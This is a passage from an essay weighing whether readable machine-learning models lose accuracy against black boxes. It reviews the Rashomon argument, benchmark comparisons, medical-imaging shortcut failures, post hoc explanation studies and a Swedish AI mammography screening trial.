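Results like this concern the worst case, and real searches often go better. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that a program took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven end points that predicted loan defaults about as well as the best black boxes tested. Searching for such trees is still slow compared with ordinary methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found that a method that looks for the best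 small tree took about a hundred times as long as one that grows a tree split by split.

### Breiman's claim and the argument from many good models

The statistician Leo Breiman, who invented the random forest, made the best-known statement that accuracy and simplicity conflict. In his 2001 "Two Cultures" paper, he wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

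Breiman also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin thinks this undermines his first observation, because if many models are nearly as accurate as the best one, some of them are probably simple.

She also thinks Breiman tested simplicity unfairly. His simple models were mostly linear models, in which each extra year of age, for example, has to add the same amount to the prediction, and decision trees built with a method he had published in 1984. That method picks each split by a rule of thumb and never checks whether a different tree of the same size would predict better. Breiman had therefore shown only that trees built this way were mediocre predictors.

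Bruce Hoadley, commenting on Breiman's essay, gave evidence from credit scoring at Fair Isaac. He found that models using anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics of a borrower did equally well on test cases. A large scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the idea into a mathematical argument. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error on the training data is within a chosen margin *θ* of the lowest:

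Rashomon set = {models *f* with error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + *θ*}.

If the best model in a class has an error of 10 percent and the margin is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class with an error of at most 11 percent.

Now suppose that the full class has 100,000 models and that the simple ones are a random sample of them. Call a model good if its true error, meaning its error on all the cases it could be applied to, is close to the lowest in the class. If 1 percent of the full class is good, 526 simple models are enough for a 99 percent guarantee that the best of them performs nearly as well as the best model overall. If only 0.1 percent is good, the guarantee requires 5,156 simple models.

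Simple models aren't really a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call this version artificial. Their second version instead assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that nearby models have similar errors. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold four separate balls of a certain size, each ball contains a simple model, so at least four simple models are nearly as accurate as the best model.

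This version depends largely on the assumption of closeness. If every good complex model has a simple neighbour with almost the same error, then so does the best one, however few good models there are. A large Rashomon set helps because the neighbour can be further away and still be accurate. But it doesn't help enough if all the simple models are far from the good ones, as straight lines are when the true relationship is a circle.

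Developers also can't check the main assumption of the first version, because it concerns errors on all possible cases and they have only a sample. Semenova and colleagues suggest looking for an indirect sign, which is that several very different learning methods all score about the same on a dataset. In that case, the Rashomon set is probably large, and searching for a simple model is likely to be worthwhile.

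### Why noise matters

The argument depends on having a reason to expect many good models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes them to randomness in the outcomes. Whether someone returns to prison within two years depends partly on events that no record contains, such as whether they find a job. Two people with identical records can therefore have different outcomes, which researchers call noise.

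Their explanation starts with noise, which makes a model's errors vary more from one sample of cases to another. Training performance then becomes a worse guide to performance on other cases. Developers notice this when they score their models on held-out data, and they switch to a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class is close to the best, so an even simpler model may do just as well.

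Some arithmetic shows how the first step works. If a model is wrong with probability *e*, its error on a single case has a variance of *e*(1 − *e*), which is 0.09 when *e* is 10 percent. If chance then reverses 20 percent of the outcomes, the model is wrong 26 percent of the time, and the variance rises to 0.19. Semenova and colleagues (2023) confirmed the third step in experiments on four datasets. As they added noise, the tree depth that did best on held-out data fell.

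Noise also shrinks the differences between models' error rates. In the earlier example, the best model overall is wrong 5 percent of the time and the best intelligible one 8 percent. If chance reverses a fifth of the outcomes, their error rates become 23 and 24.8 percent. The gap falls from 3 points to 1.8. Because the errors vary more, the gap also takes more cases to detect.

But the gap remains, so with enough data a developer could still find the better model and gain those 1.8 points. Noise therefore favours intelligible models mainly by making a given amount of data less informative, which is another form of Dziugaite and colleagues' estimation error. Rudin's theory explains why neural networks often don't improve on simpler methods for many noisy problems at the amounts of data people usually have, but she overstates this when she writes that they "can't".

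### Where the argument fails

Rudin herself limits the argument to noisy problems in which simple functions can come close to complex ones. She contrasts these with recognising objects in pictures. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the right answer is not a matter of chance. On problems like this, a complex model can keep improving until it makes almost no mistakes, and simple models may be much less accurate.

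Complex models don't always have an advantage when data has no noise. Almost any learning method does well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Rudin and colleagues explain that the digits are far enough apart for many different models to separate them. Simple models do poorly when a complicated rule links the inputs to the answer and cases with different answers look very similar.

Noise and complexity can also occur together. A patient's survival may depend partly on chance and partly on an interaction among ten measurements. If the simple models can't represent that interaction, they will miss it no matter how random the rest of the outcome is. If developers know only that their outcomes are noisy, a search for a simple model is promising, but they still have to carry it out.

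### Copying a black box

A hospital that already uses a black box might ask for a readable copy of it instead of a new model. This is harder, because the copy has to match the black box's outputs, which contain no noise and follow a fixed rule that may be very complicated. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between how simple a copy is and how closely it matches, even on data where a readable model trained on the real outcomes would be just as accurate as the black box.

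Suppose a black box and a scorecard each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 of 100 patients, and they disagree about 10. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, and because their totals are equal, each is right five times. Someone who wants correct predictions therefore has no reason to prefer either. But if the goal is to copy the black box, all 10 disagreements count against the scorecard, including the five where it was right. To remove them, the developers would have to make the scorecard more complicated without making it more accurate.

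People can avoid this problem by replacing the black box instead of keeping it and explaining it afterwards with a simpler model. Evidence that simple explanations match a complex model badly therefore doesn't show that simple models predict badly.

Developers can still learn from a black box without copying it. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, used one to find which combinations of variables matter. They then built a readable model with those combinations and trained it on the real outcomes, so it wasn't trained to reproduce the black box's mistakes.

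### What the comparisons found

The favourite example of those who deny a trade-off is a set of credit records that FICO, the American credit scoring company, released for a competition in 2018. Contestants had to explain black boxes, because the organisers believed that no readable model would be accurate enough. Rudin and colleagues report the results of several methods on these records, averaged over ten tests:

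| Method | Percent correct |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8 |

Boosted trees are a black box made of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The readable two-layer additive model produces a score for each category of information, such as missed payments, and then combines those scores. It was the most accurate, but each method's result varied by about two points from test to test, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The similarly accurate models also relied on different variables. The boosted trees depended most on an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, which the additive model hardly used, as one would expect if many different models fit the data about equally well.

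These borrowers were unusually hard to predict, and no method got three-quarters of them right. Simple models should do best on this kind of task. The evidence so far also comes largely from one group. Rudin wrote *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* and co-wrote the study of mortality scorecards by Zhu and colleagues. Comparisons by other researchers on other kinds of data are therefore especially useful.

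The largest recent study, by Billa and colleagues, tested sixteen readable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. The task was to predict a number in 137 of them and to choose between two answers in the other 79. The study compared the readable methods only with one another, so its results cannot show how much less accurate they are than black boxes, if at all.

They do show that the choice of readable method matters a great deal. For predicting numbers, linear models were among the weakest, and a method called the explainable boosting machine was the strongest. It is a kind of additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

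prediction = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(heart rate) + ...

With an additive model, a doctor can see from the curve for age, for example, that risk is flat until 60 and then climbs steeply. Developers can add a few terms for pairs of variables that matter in combination. Anyone who compared a black box only with linear regression would blame intelligibility for errors that an additive model could have avoided. In binary classification, the explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model, had a slight lead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

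Billa and colleagues also describe a 2025 comparison in which Kruschel and colleagues focused on additive models and found strong evidence against a general trade-off between performance and interpretability.

Jia and colleagues did include black boxes. They ranked six methods by their average error in predicting numbers on small datasets, with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than 10 variables. A black box called TabPFN did best, with an average rank of 1.63, where 1 is the best possible. The explainable boosting machine, with four added combinations of variables, averaged 2.26, ahead of XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, at 3.30. Linear regression averaged 4.33 and a single decision tree 4.78.

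Average ranks don't show how large the differences are. A method that wins every time by a hundredth of a percent has the same rank as one that wins every time by ten percent, so a buyer can't tell from these ranks how much accuracy TabPFN would add. They do show that the readable model beat the boosted trees on small datasets, as one would expect if its lower estimation error made up for a higher approximation error.

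TabPFN's success is harder to fit into that explanation, since a large neural network trained on only a few hundred cases should have high estimation error. But its developers first trained TabPFN on a great many artificial datasets, and it applies what it learned from them to each new table. Black boxes of this kind can do well even when the buyer has little data, so scarce data may be a weaker argument for readable models than it was when every model had to learn from the buyer's records alone.

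### Datasets where simple models fall behind

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares methods on seven tables and reports the size of each gap. It uses a score called macro F1, which is higher when a model finds more of the cases in each category and raises fewer false alarms. Macro F1 counts rare categories as much as common ones, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Number of cases | XGBoost (black box) | Logistic regression | Single tree | XNNTab |
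|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 48,842 | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| Lost bank customers | 10,000 | 0.750 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| Forest type | 581,012 | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| Gestures | 9,873 | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

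On the first four datasets, the better of the two simple models comes within 0.04 of XGBoost. It is 0.10 behind on forest type and 0.19 behind on gestures. A buyer who cares only about accuracy would reject both simple models for recognising gestures.

The theory helps explain these results. The forest data have by far the most cases, so a complex model can use its flexibility without much estimation error. The car ratings follow fixed rules and contain no noise. Logistic regression fails on them because it can only add up separate effects. A tree can represent rules that combine several conditions, and it does almost as well as XGBoost. The gesture results are harder to explain by size or noise alone, and the simple models probably can't represent the patterns in those data well.

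XNNTab, Elhadri and colleagues' method, nearly closes the accuracy gap on the gesture data. It splits the internal signals of an ordinary neural network into a larger number of features, each meant to stand for one thing. A second program then looks for a rule describing the cases in which a feature is most active. In the income data, for example, one feature responds to unmarried people aged 22 or under who work at most 32 hours a week. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the features.

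Whether the result is intelligible depends on how strict a standard one applies. That rule covers only 38 percent of the cases that strongly activate its feature, so it describes only part of what the feature responds to. A prediction involves about three features on average for spam, which a person can easily examine, but 115 for forest type. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that their program cannot always find a rule. XNNTab has narrowed the accuracy gap partly by being less intelligible than a scorecard, and it is still 0.06 behind XGBoost on forest type.

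The comparison has another limitation, which works in the opposite direction. It includes no additive model with combinations of variables, the kind that did so well in the tests by Jia and colleagues. Such a model might close part of the gap between XGBoost and the two simple models.

### Images and language

Each column in a hospital table has its own meaning. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that swapping two columns loses no information. Swapping the pixels of a photograph would destroy the image, because it depends on how they are arranged.

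This is a serious problem for the readable methods that work on tables. An additive model could give each pixel its own curve, but the brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether a picture shows a cat. The model would need terms for combinations of pixels. With 15 variables there are 105 possible pairs, but a small picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 variables and about 50 million pairs, and recognising a cat takes combinations of far more than two pixels. Trees have the same difficulty, since each split usually tests one variable.

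Neural networks can represent such combinations, but in a form that is hard to read. Seet and colleagues describe one reason, called superposition. A network represents more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several unrelated features and has no single role.

Seet and colleagues describe a training method by Liu and colleagues that places neurons in an imaginary space and penalises long connections. The resulting networks divide into separate parts and are easier to understand, and they perform only slightly worse, but Liu and colleagues tested the method only on small tasks.

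Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a related idea to language models in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. They trained models in which nearly all the connections between neurons have a weight of zero, which let them pick out the small set of connections that carried out a simple task. Removing more connections made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models offered a better combination of interpretability and capability, but the researchers found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of remaining connections. Leading language models are far larger.

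For these tasks, the simple argument's conclusion is therefore close to the truth at present, though its reasoning is no better than before. The loss of accuracy comes from the complexity of the patterns, the amount of data available, and the lack of a method for finding readable models that capture such patterns. The three-list rule for diagnosing a disease illustrates that a good readable model might exist even if nobody can find it. Nobody has shown whether one exists for general language tasks.

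Language models offer another kind of intelligibility, because they can write out their solutions for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this with school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its written solutions became harder to check. They then trained one model to write correct solutions that a smaller model would accept as correct, while training another to get wrong solutions accepted. People working under time pressure became better at judging the solutions of the first of these two models. Its answers also became more accurate, but they improved less than those of the model rewarded only for correct answers.

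This directly measures accuracy lost to a demand for intelligibility, but the demand is unusual because it applies to the network's solutions rather than to the network itself. People can check whether a solution is right, but the solution doesn't show how the network arrived at it. The loss may also be avoidable. A developer could train one model only to get the right answer and a second to rewrite its solution clearly, so the demand for clarity wouldn't affect the first model. It's unclear whether the second model could explain every solution without changing it.

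### How to settle the question for one task

For tables of noisy data, Rudin and colleagues suggest that developers first train several black boxes to find out what accuracy is achievable, then try to match it with modern readable methods. They recommend starting with additive models, which are quick to train, and moving to small trees, scorecards or additive models with pairs of variables if necessary. Developers must test the black boxes and the readable models on the same held-out cases.

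The developers have to decide before they start what counts as readable and for whom. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels of splits, because deeper trees can have hundreds or thousands of splits. If the developers choose the limit after seeing the scores, they will be tempted to call the winning model readable.

The number of test cases matters too, because a small test can't reliably distinguish a small difference in accuracy from chance. Suppose a black box and a scorecard disagree about one patient in ten, and the black box is really one percentage point more accurate. In a test on 1,000 patients, they will disagree about roughly 100, and the black box will typically be right about 55 of them. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. With 10,000 patients, the typical split is 550 to 450, and equally good models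 would produce one at least that uneven less than once in 500 tests. Most of the datasets in these comparisons are too small to detect a difference of one point.

It also helps to repeat the comparison with a quarter, a half and all of the training data. If the black box gains on the readable model each time, it will probably gain further as the hospital collects more records, so a tie today may not hold in five years. The tie is more likely to last if both models improve at about the same rate.

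If a readable model matches the best black box on enough cases, the developers know that requiring readability reduces accuracy little or not at all on patients like those in the test. If every readable model they try is less accurate, the result is less conclusive, because a better one may exist that their methods did not find. For small trees, some programs can now search a whole class and prove that no other tree in it fits the training data better, so a failed search cannot explain the tree's lower accuracy. No comparable search exists for images and language. A buyer who cares only about accuracy and has to choose today should take the black box for those tasks, unless there is reason to doubt that it will do as well on new cases as it did on the test.

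## Can testing alone show how a system will do on new cases?

Developers usually take their test cases from the same hospitals as their training cases. If a system relies on something peculiar to those hospitals, that reliance will raise its test score. Cases from other hospitals can reveal the problem, but a buyer can't test a system everywhere, or on patients who have not yet fallen ill. People can instead inspect how the system works, but this helps only if they can recognise such faults.

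### X-ray systems that recognised the hospital

For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2 percent) than in those from the NIH (1.2 percent) or Indiana (1.0 percent).

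A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had a ranking score of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the higher score came from differences between the two sources rather than from signs of pneumonia. Rating every Mount Sinai patient as a higher risk than every NIH patient, without looking at any X-rays, would have scored 0.861. When the researchers scored the network on each source separately, it got 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

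The network could exploit the difference because X-rays carry traces of where they come from. A second network, trained only to identify the source, did so correctly for 99.95 percent of the NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the source, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

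To check this account, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Five percent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each source.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH (percent) | Ranking score on held-out images from both | Ranking score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 / 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
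| 0.1 / 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1 / 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The five networks ranked in exactly the opposite order in Indiana from their order on the test, so a buyer there who went by test scores would have picked the worst one. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the exact order might not hold in a larger sample, but the drop for each of the four unbalanced networks was too large to be due to chance.

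A misleading score can still lead to a good choice. In the original data, the network trained on both sources had the most inflated score, but it also did better in Indiana than the networks trained on the NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756). With so few cases, these differences may be due to chance. A buyer choosing among several systems needs to know how they would rank on new cases, and an inflated score is harmless if it leaves that ranking unchanged.

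The same problem can arise within one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network correctly identified the department for each of 6,254 images. The researchers noticed the visible differences only when they inspected the images by hand.

Two years later the same thing happened on a larger scale with COVID-19. Many developers had combined X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such systems and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals, where the systems lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler networks lost as much. In Physics World's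 *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing a network's design had little effect, while collecting better data had a large one.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a fault. Their networks could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at new hospitals as well as old ones. If more men than women were infected in both places, a system that partly guessed from sex would pass the outside test. A buyer who wants only accuracy benefits from this pattern while it lasts. But it becomes an unreliable shortcut at a hospital where infected men and women are equally common, and the system may never have been tested at one.

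### Equal test scores, different systems

In these examples the training data contained a misleading pattern. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) identified a different problem, which they call underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure can produce many models with equally good test scores, and the data may not determine which of them will do well elsewhere. The same abundance of good models makes Rudin hopeful about finding a simple one.

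They trained 50 networks to recognise objects in photographs, using the same data and procedure and varying only the random numbers that set the networks' starting values. On the ordinary test the networks got 75.9 percent right on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, so they looked interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

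D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in medical systems. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies gave about equally reliable risk estimates on all the familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. In a second experiment, ten copies of a network for skin conditions varied in how well they performed on particular skin types. The researchers call this result exploratory, and the variation was hard to explain by chance for only one of the four skin types they examined.

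If a developer retrains a system on the same data, the new copy may have the same test score and still behave differently on images from an unfamiliar camera. Good results for last year's version at a dozen hospitals are therefore only indirect evidence of how this year's version will perform.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend more testing that is also more targeted. Developers can score a system separately on different groups of patients, try it on data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one feature of an input that shouldn't affect the output and check whether it does. They can do all this without following the system's steps. But someone has to think of the right test and have the data to run it. The researchers could discover the problem with the fifth camera only because they had images from that camera.

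### Do current systems still do this?

All these systems are at least six years old. Many developers of medical imaging systems now start from foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge, varied datasets and then adapted to particular tasks. A review, *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026), says they show promise for working across hospitals, scanners and populations. Another, *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025), warns that a model that excels in one clinical setting may fail in another.

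An experiment on microscope slides supports the warning. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) compared five leading foundation models on slides from several scanners. If a model ignored the scanner, its internal descriptions of a specimen would be similar whichever machine produced the image. On the researchers' plot, four of the models visibly grouped the images by scanner. The fifth looked unaffected, but measurements showed that its descriptions also varied with the scanner.

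A model can recognise the scanner and still predict correctly. The scanner becomes a shortcut when most patients with the disease are scanned on one machine, as they were in Zech and colleagues' data. Still, when the researchers trained an extra step to make the descriptions less dependent on the scanner, all five models also became better at predicting mutations in the EGFR gene, which suggests that this dependence had reduced their accuracy to some extent.

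*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of a mammography system on about 116,000 cases from five screening services with different patients and practices. The system's performance held up in all five. It found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first human reader, although it would also have recalled more women for further tests (6.5 percent against 5.5). So the old fault persists in some current systems, while others work well in several places, and a buyer cannot tell from a system's test score in one place which kind it is.

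### The pneumonia patients with asthma

A system can also pass tests at every hospital and still be dangerous to use. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a well-known example in 2015. Researchers had trained several models to estimate which patients with pneumonia would die, and a neural network was the most accurate. But it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals typically sent them straight to intensive care, which improved their chances of survival. A hospital that used the estimates to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

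Caruana and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer readable models. The researchers had noticed the pattern in a set of readable rules learned from the same records and concluded that the network must have learned it too. The network's test score did not reveal the problem, because the held-out patients with asthma had also received intensive care and tended to survive. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight for asthma and correct it.

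London thinks they blamed the model for a mistake in the question. The network estimated the risk of death under the care that patients normally receive, and it was right about asthma. Every other patient in the records had been treated too, so none of the estimates measured the danger of untreated pneumonia. A hospital could use them to find patients who are likely to die despite standard care and may need more care. London thinks nobody should have expected the system to answer the causal question of what would happen if the hospital changed a patient's care. He adds that with detailed records of treatment, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. But those records would have to include many patients with asthma who didn't get intensive care, and there are few such patients if hospitals give it to nearly everyone with asthma.

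The case matters even to someone who wants only accuracy. Suppose that 5 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma die with intensive care and 20 percent without it. A model that predicts 50 deaths per 1,000 of these patients will be right in any test on past records, because those patients received intensive care. If the hospital starts sending such patients home, 200 per 1,000 will die. London is right that the prediction was correct, but it stops being correct once doctors act on it.

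Most kinds of further testing would not have helped. Other hospitals probably treat asthma in the same way, so their records would contain the same pattern. A trial in which doctors didn't see the system's output would leave patients' care unchanged and confirm the low estimates. Testing would have exposed the error only if doctors had followed the system and patients had died as a result, but researchers found it without such a trial by reading the system's rules.

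However, the researchers could have found this fault without following a model's steps. Anyone with access to the network could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and watched the estimate fall. The researchers got the idea of looking at asthma from the readable rules, and they knew from medicine that the pattern was odd. They might have passed over a misleading pattern that looked sensible. Someone who began with London's question, about what care the patients in the records had received, could have foreseen the danger before training any model.

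### Controlled tests of inspection

The asthma story is about a fault that people found, so we can't use it to estimate how many faults they miss. To measure that, researchers have to plant faults in models and see whether people find them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. Given only the backgrounds, the network labelled 97 percent of them as the animal that had appeared there in training. The researchers then applied fifteen post hoc explanation methods to the network, and the heat maps emphasised the background.

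People made less use of this than one might hope. In the same study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw each model's predictions with heat maps and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 to 5. Depending on the type of heat map, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model and 2 or 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended the model. They firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

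A second study made the task more realistic by not telling some of the inspectors what the fault was. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three kinds of signal (a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to an image switched the model's prediction to the category associated with that signal more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10 percent of the time.

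An inspector who doesn't know about the hospital tag may well examine only images without one. So the researchers compared the explanations that faulty and sound models produced for ordinary images. If the explanations look alike, the inspector gets no warning. None of the methods could reliably reveal an unknown signal in this way. Some heat maps also made a sound model appear to rely on a planted signal when it didn't, which would lead a buyer to reject a good system.

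The researchers then asked 200 people to judge models that identify dog breeds. They warned only one group about possible planted signals. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: a heat map, a score for how much the model relied on named concepts, or a list of the training images that most influenced it. Without a warning, none of the explanations was effective for finding the fault. Even with a warning, only the concept scores worked, and only for signals that people could easily see. Inspection this unreliable would add almost nothing to the accuracy that the hospital buyer in the earlier example could expect.

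*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and concludes that some explanations may reveal them. Both results could be right, because an explanation may contain a trace of the fault that a suitable measurement can detect but a person looking at the picture would not notice.

Explanations did help DeGrave and colleagues find the cause of a failure that testing had revealed. Their heat maps of the COVID-19 networks often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. To check the maps, they swapped the markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The network's estimated odds of infection fell by a factor of about 280 for the first and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. Both changes were far larger than those from swapping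 random patches of the same size. The researchers already knew from tests at other hospitals that something was wrong, so they were closer to Adebayo and colleagues' forewarned group.

Knowing why a network fails on new cases can then help researchers make it more accurate. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) built on the finding that networks predict pneumonia partly from the direction in which an X-ray was taken, since technicians often take it from the front when a patient is too ill to stand. The researchers trained a network to ignore the direction, and it did better at an outside hospital than the standard version.

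People can also look for shortcuts without explaining a model. Patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest drain when they are X-rayed, so a network may learn to spot the drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) showed this by removing the images with drains from the test, which lowered performance. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined the data instead of the model. If a program that responds only to an image's sharpness can tell infected patients from uninfected ones, the dataset contains a shortcut. The researchers found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in one popular COVID-19 collection, but not in three others that medical professionals had put together. Like the concept scores, both methods depend on someone suspecting a particular feature.

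Adebayo and colleagues' results count more against post hoc explanations of image networks than against models that people can read directly. If a scorecard gave 12 points for a hospital tag, a reader would see that without a heat map. Readers can also see faults in a readable model that they didn't think to look for. For the X-ray tasks, though, nobody has a scorecard accurate enough to use, so the choice is between imperfect explanations and more tests.

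### London's programme of testing

London would rely on tests. He compares a predictive system to a drug, which regulators approve for stated uses. Developers would have to say what a system is for, and regulators would limit it to tasks on which it had proved accurate. Developers would first test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real hospitals and look for conditions that make it inaccurate. Before hospitals adopted it, a prospective trial would compare it with standard care by following new patients and measuring outcomes that matter to them. Afterwards, hospitals would keep checking its accuracy as their practices changed.

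Testing on several datasets exposed Zech and colleagues' unbalanced networks. Stating the system's purpose might have prevented the misuse of the pneumonia estimates. A system may also do worse on later cases, a problem that continued checks can address but no test before adoption can. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect COVID-19, using X-rays taken at one institution, mostly in 2020. Its ranking score was 0.76 on held-out images from that collection, but 0.67 on a collection from the same institution that ran to the start of 2022.

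Rare errors are harder to catch by testing. Suppose a hospital tries a system on 300 patients and sees no dangerous mistakes. If the system made one in every 100 cases, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the hospital would need about 30,000 patients similar to those the system will treat later. Monitoring detects a failure only after the system has begun to fail.

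### The Swedish mammography trial

The best example of what London has in mind is a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women. The trial randomly assigned women either to the ordinary procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one supported by AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones. The software also helped the radiologists interpret the images.

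*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the trial's interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, again with no more false alarms.

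Nobody had to explain how the software recognises a tumour to obtain this result. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend readable systems against London. They point out that a system's accuracy in validation does not establish that patients will benefit, because much depends on how doctors respond to it. The trial also answers this objection, because the Swedish researchers measured radiologists and software working together, so the figures already include the doctors' responses.

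The percentages can rise even when screening misses just as many cancers. They compare the cancers that screening found with those that came to light before the next screening. Suppose screening finds 74 cancers and misses 26, a rate of 74 percent. If it also finds 33 tumours that would never have caused symptoms, the rate rises to 107 out of 133, or about 80 percent, although it still misses 26. The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings therefore matters too. It was 12 percent lower with AI, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

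Women in the trial were assigned at random, so differences between the women or their hospitals are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. That makes the result reliable for Swedish women screened in those years, with that software and those scanners. It doesn't establish how the same software would do in a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, or where women have different rates of cancer. The consistent results from five screening services make good performance elsewhere more plausible, but they are also tests in particular places and don't establish how the software would do at a sixth service.

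Testing also takes time, and developers may update their software before it is finished. The researchers had to wait for cancers to appear between screenings before they could calculate the final figures. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments suggest that the new version may not behave like the old one on unfamiliar images. A hospital could avoid some of this waiting if an inspector could show that both versions recognise tumours in the same way, but nobody can yet show that for networks of this kind.

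### An experiment that could settle the question

A buyer who wants only accuracy needs to know whether inspecting a system or testing it further better predicts its failures on new cases, given the same resources. None of these studies compared the two. Adebayo and colleagues compared people who had explanations with people who had only predictions, but did not let the second group run more tests in the time the first group spent on explanations.

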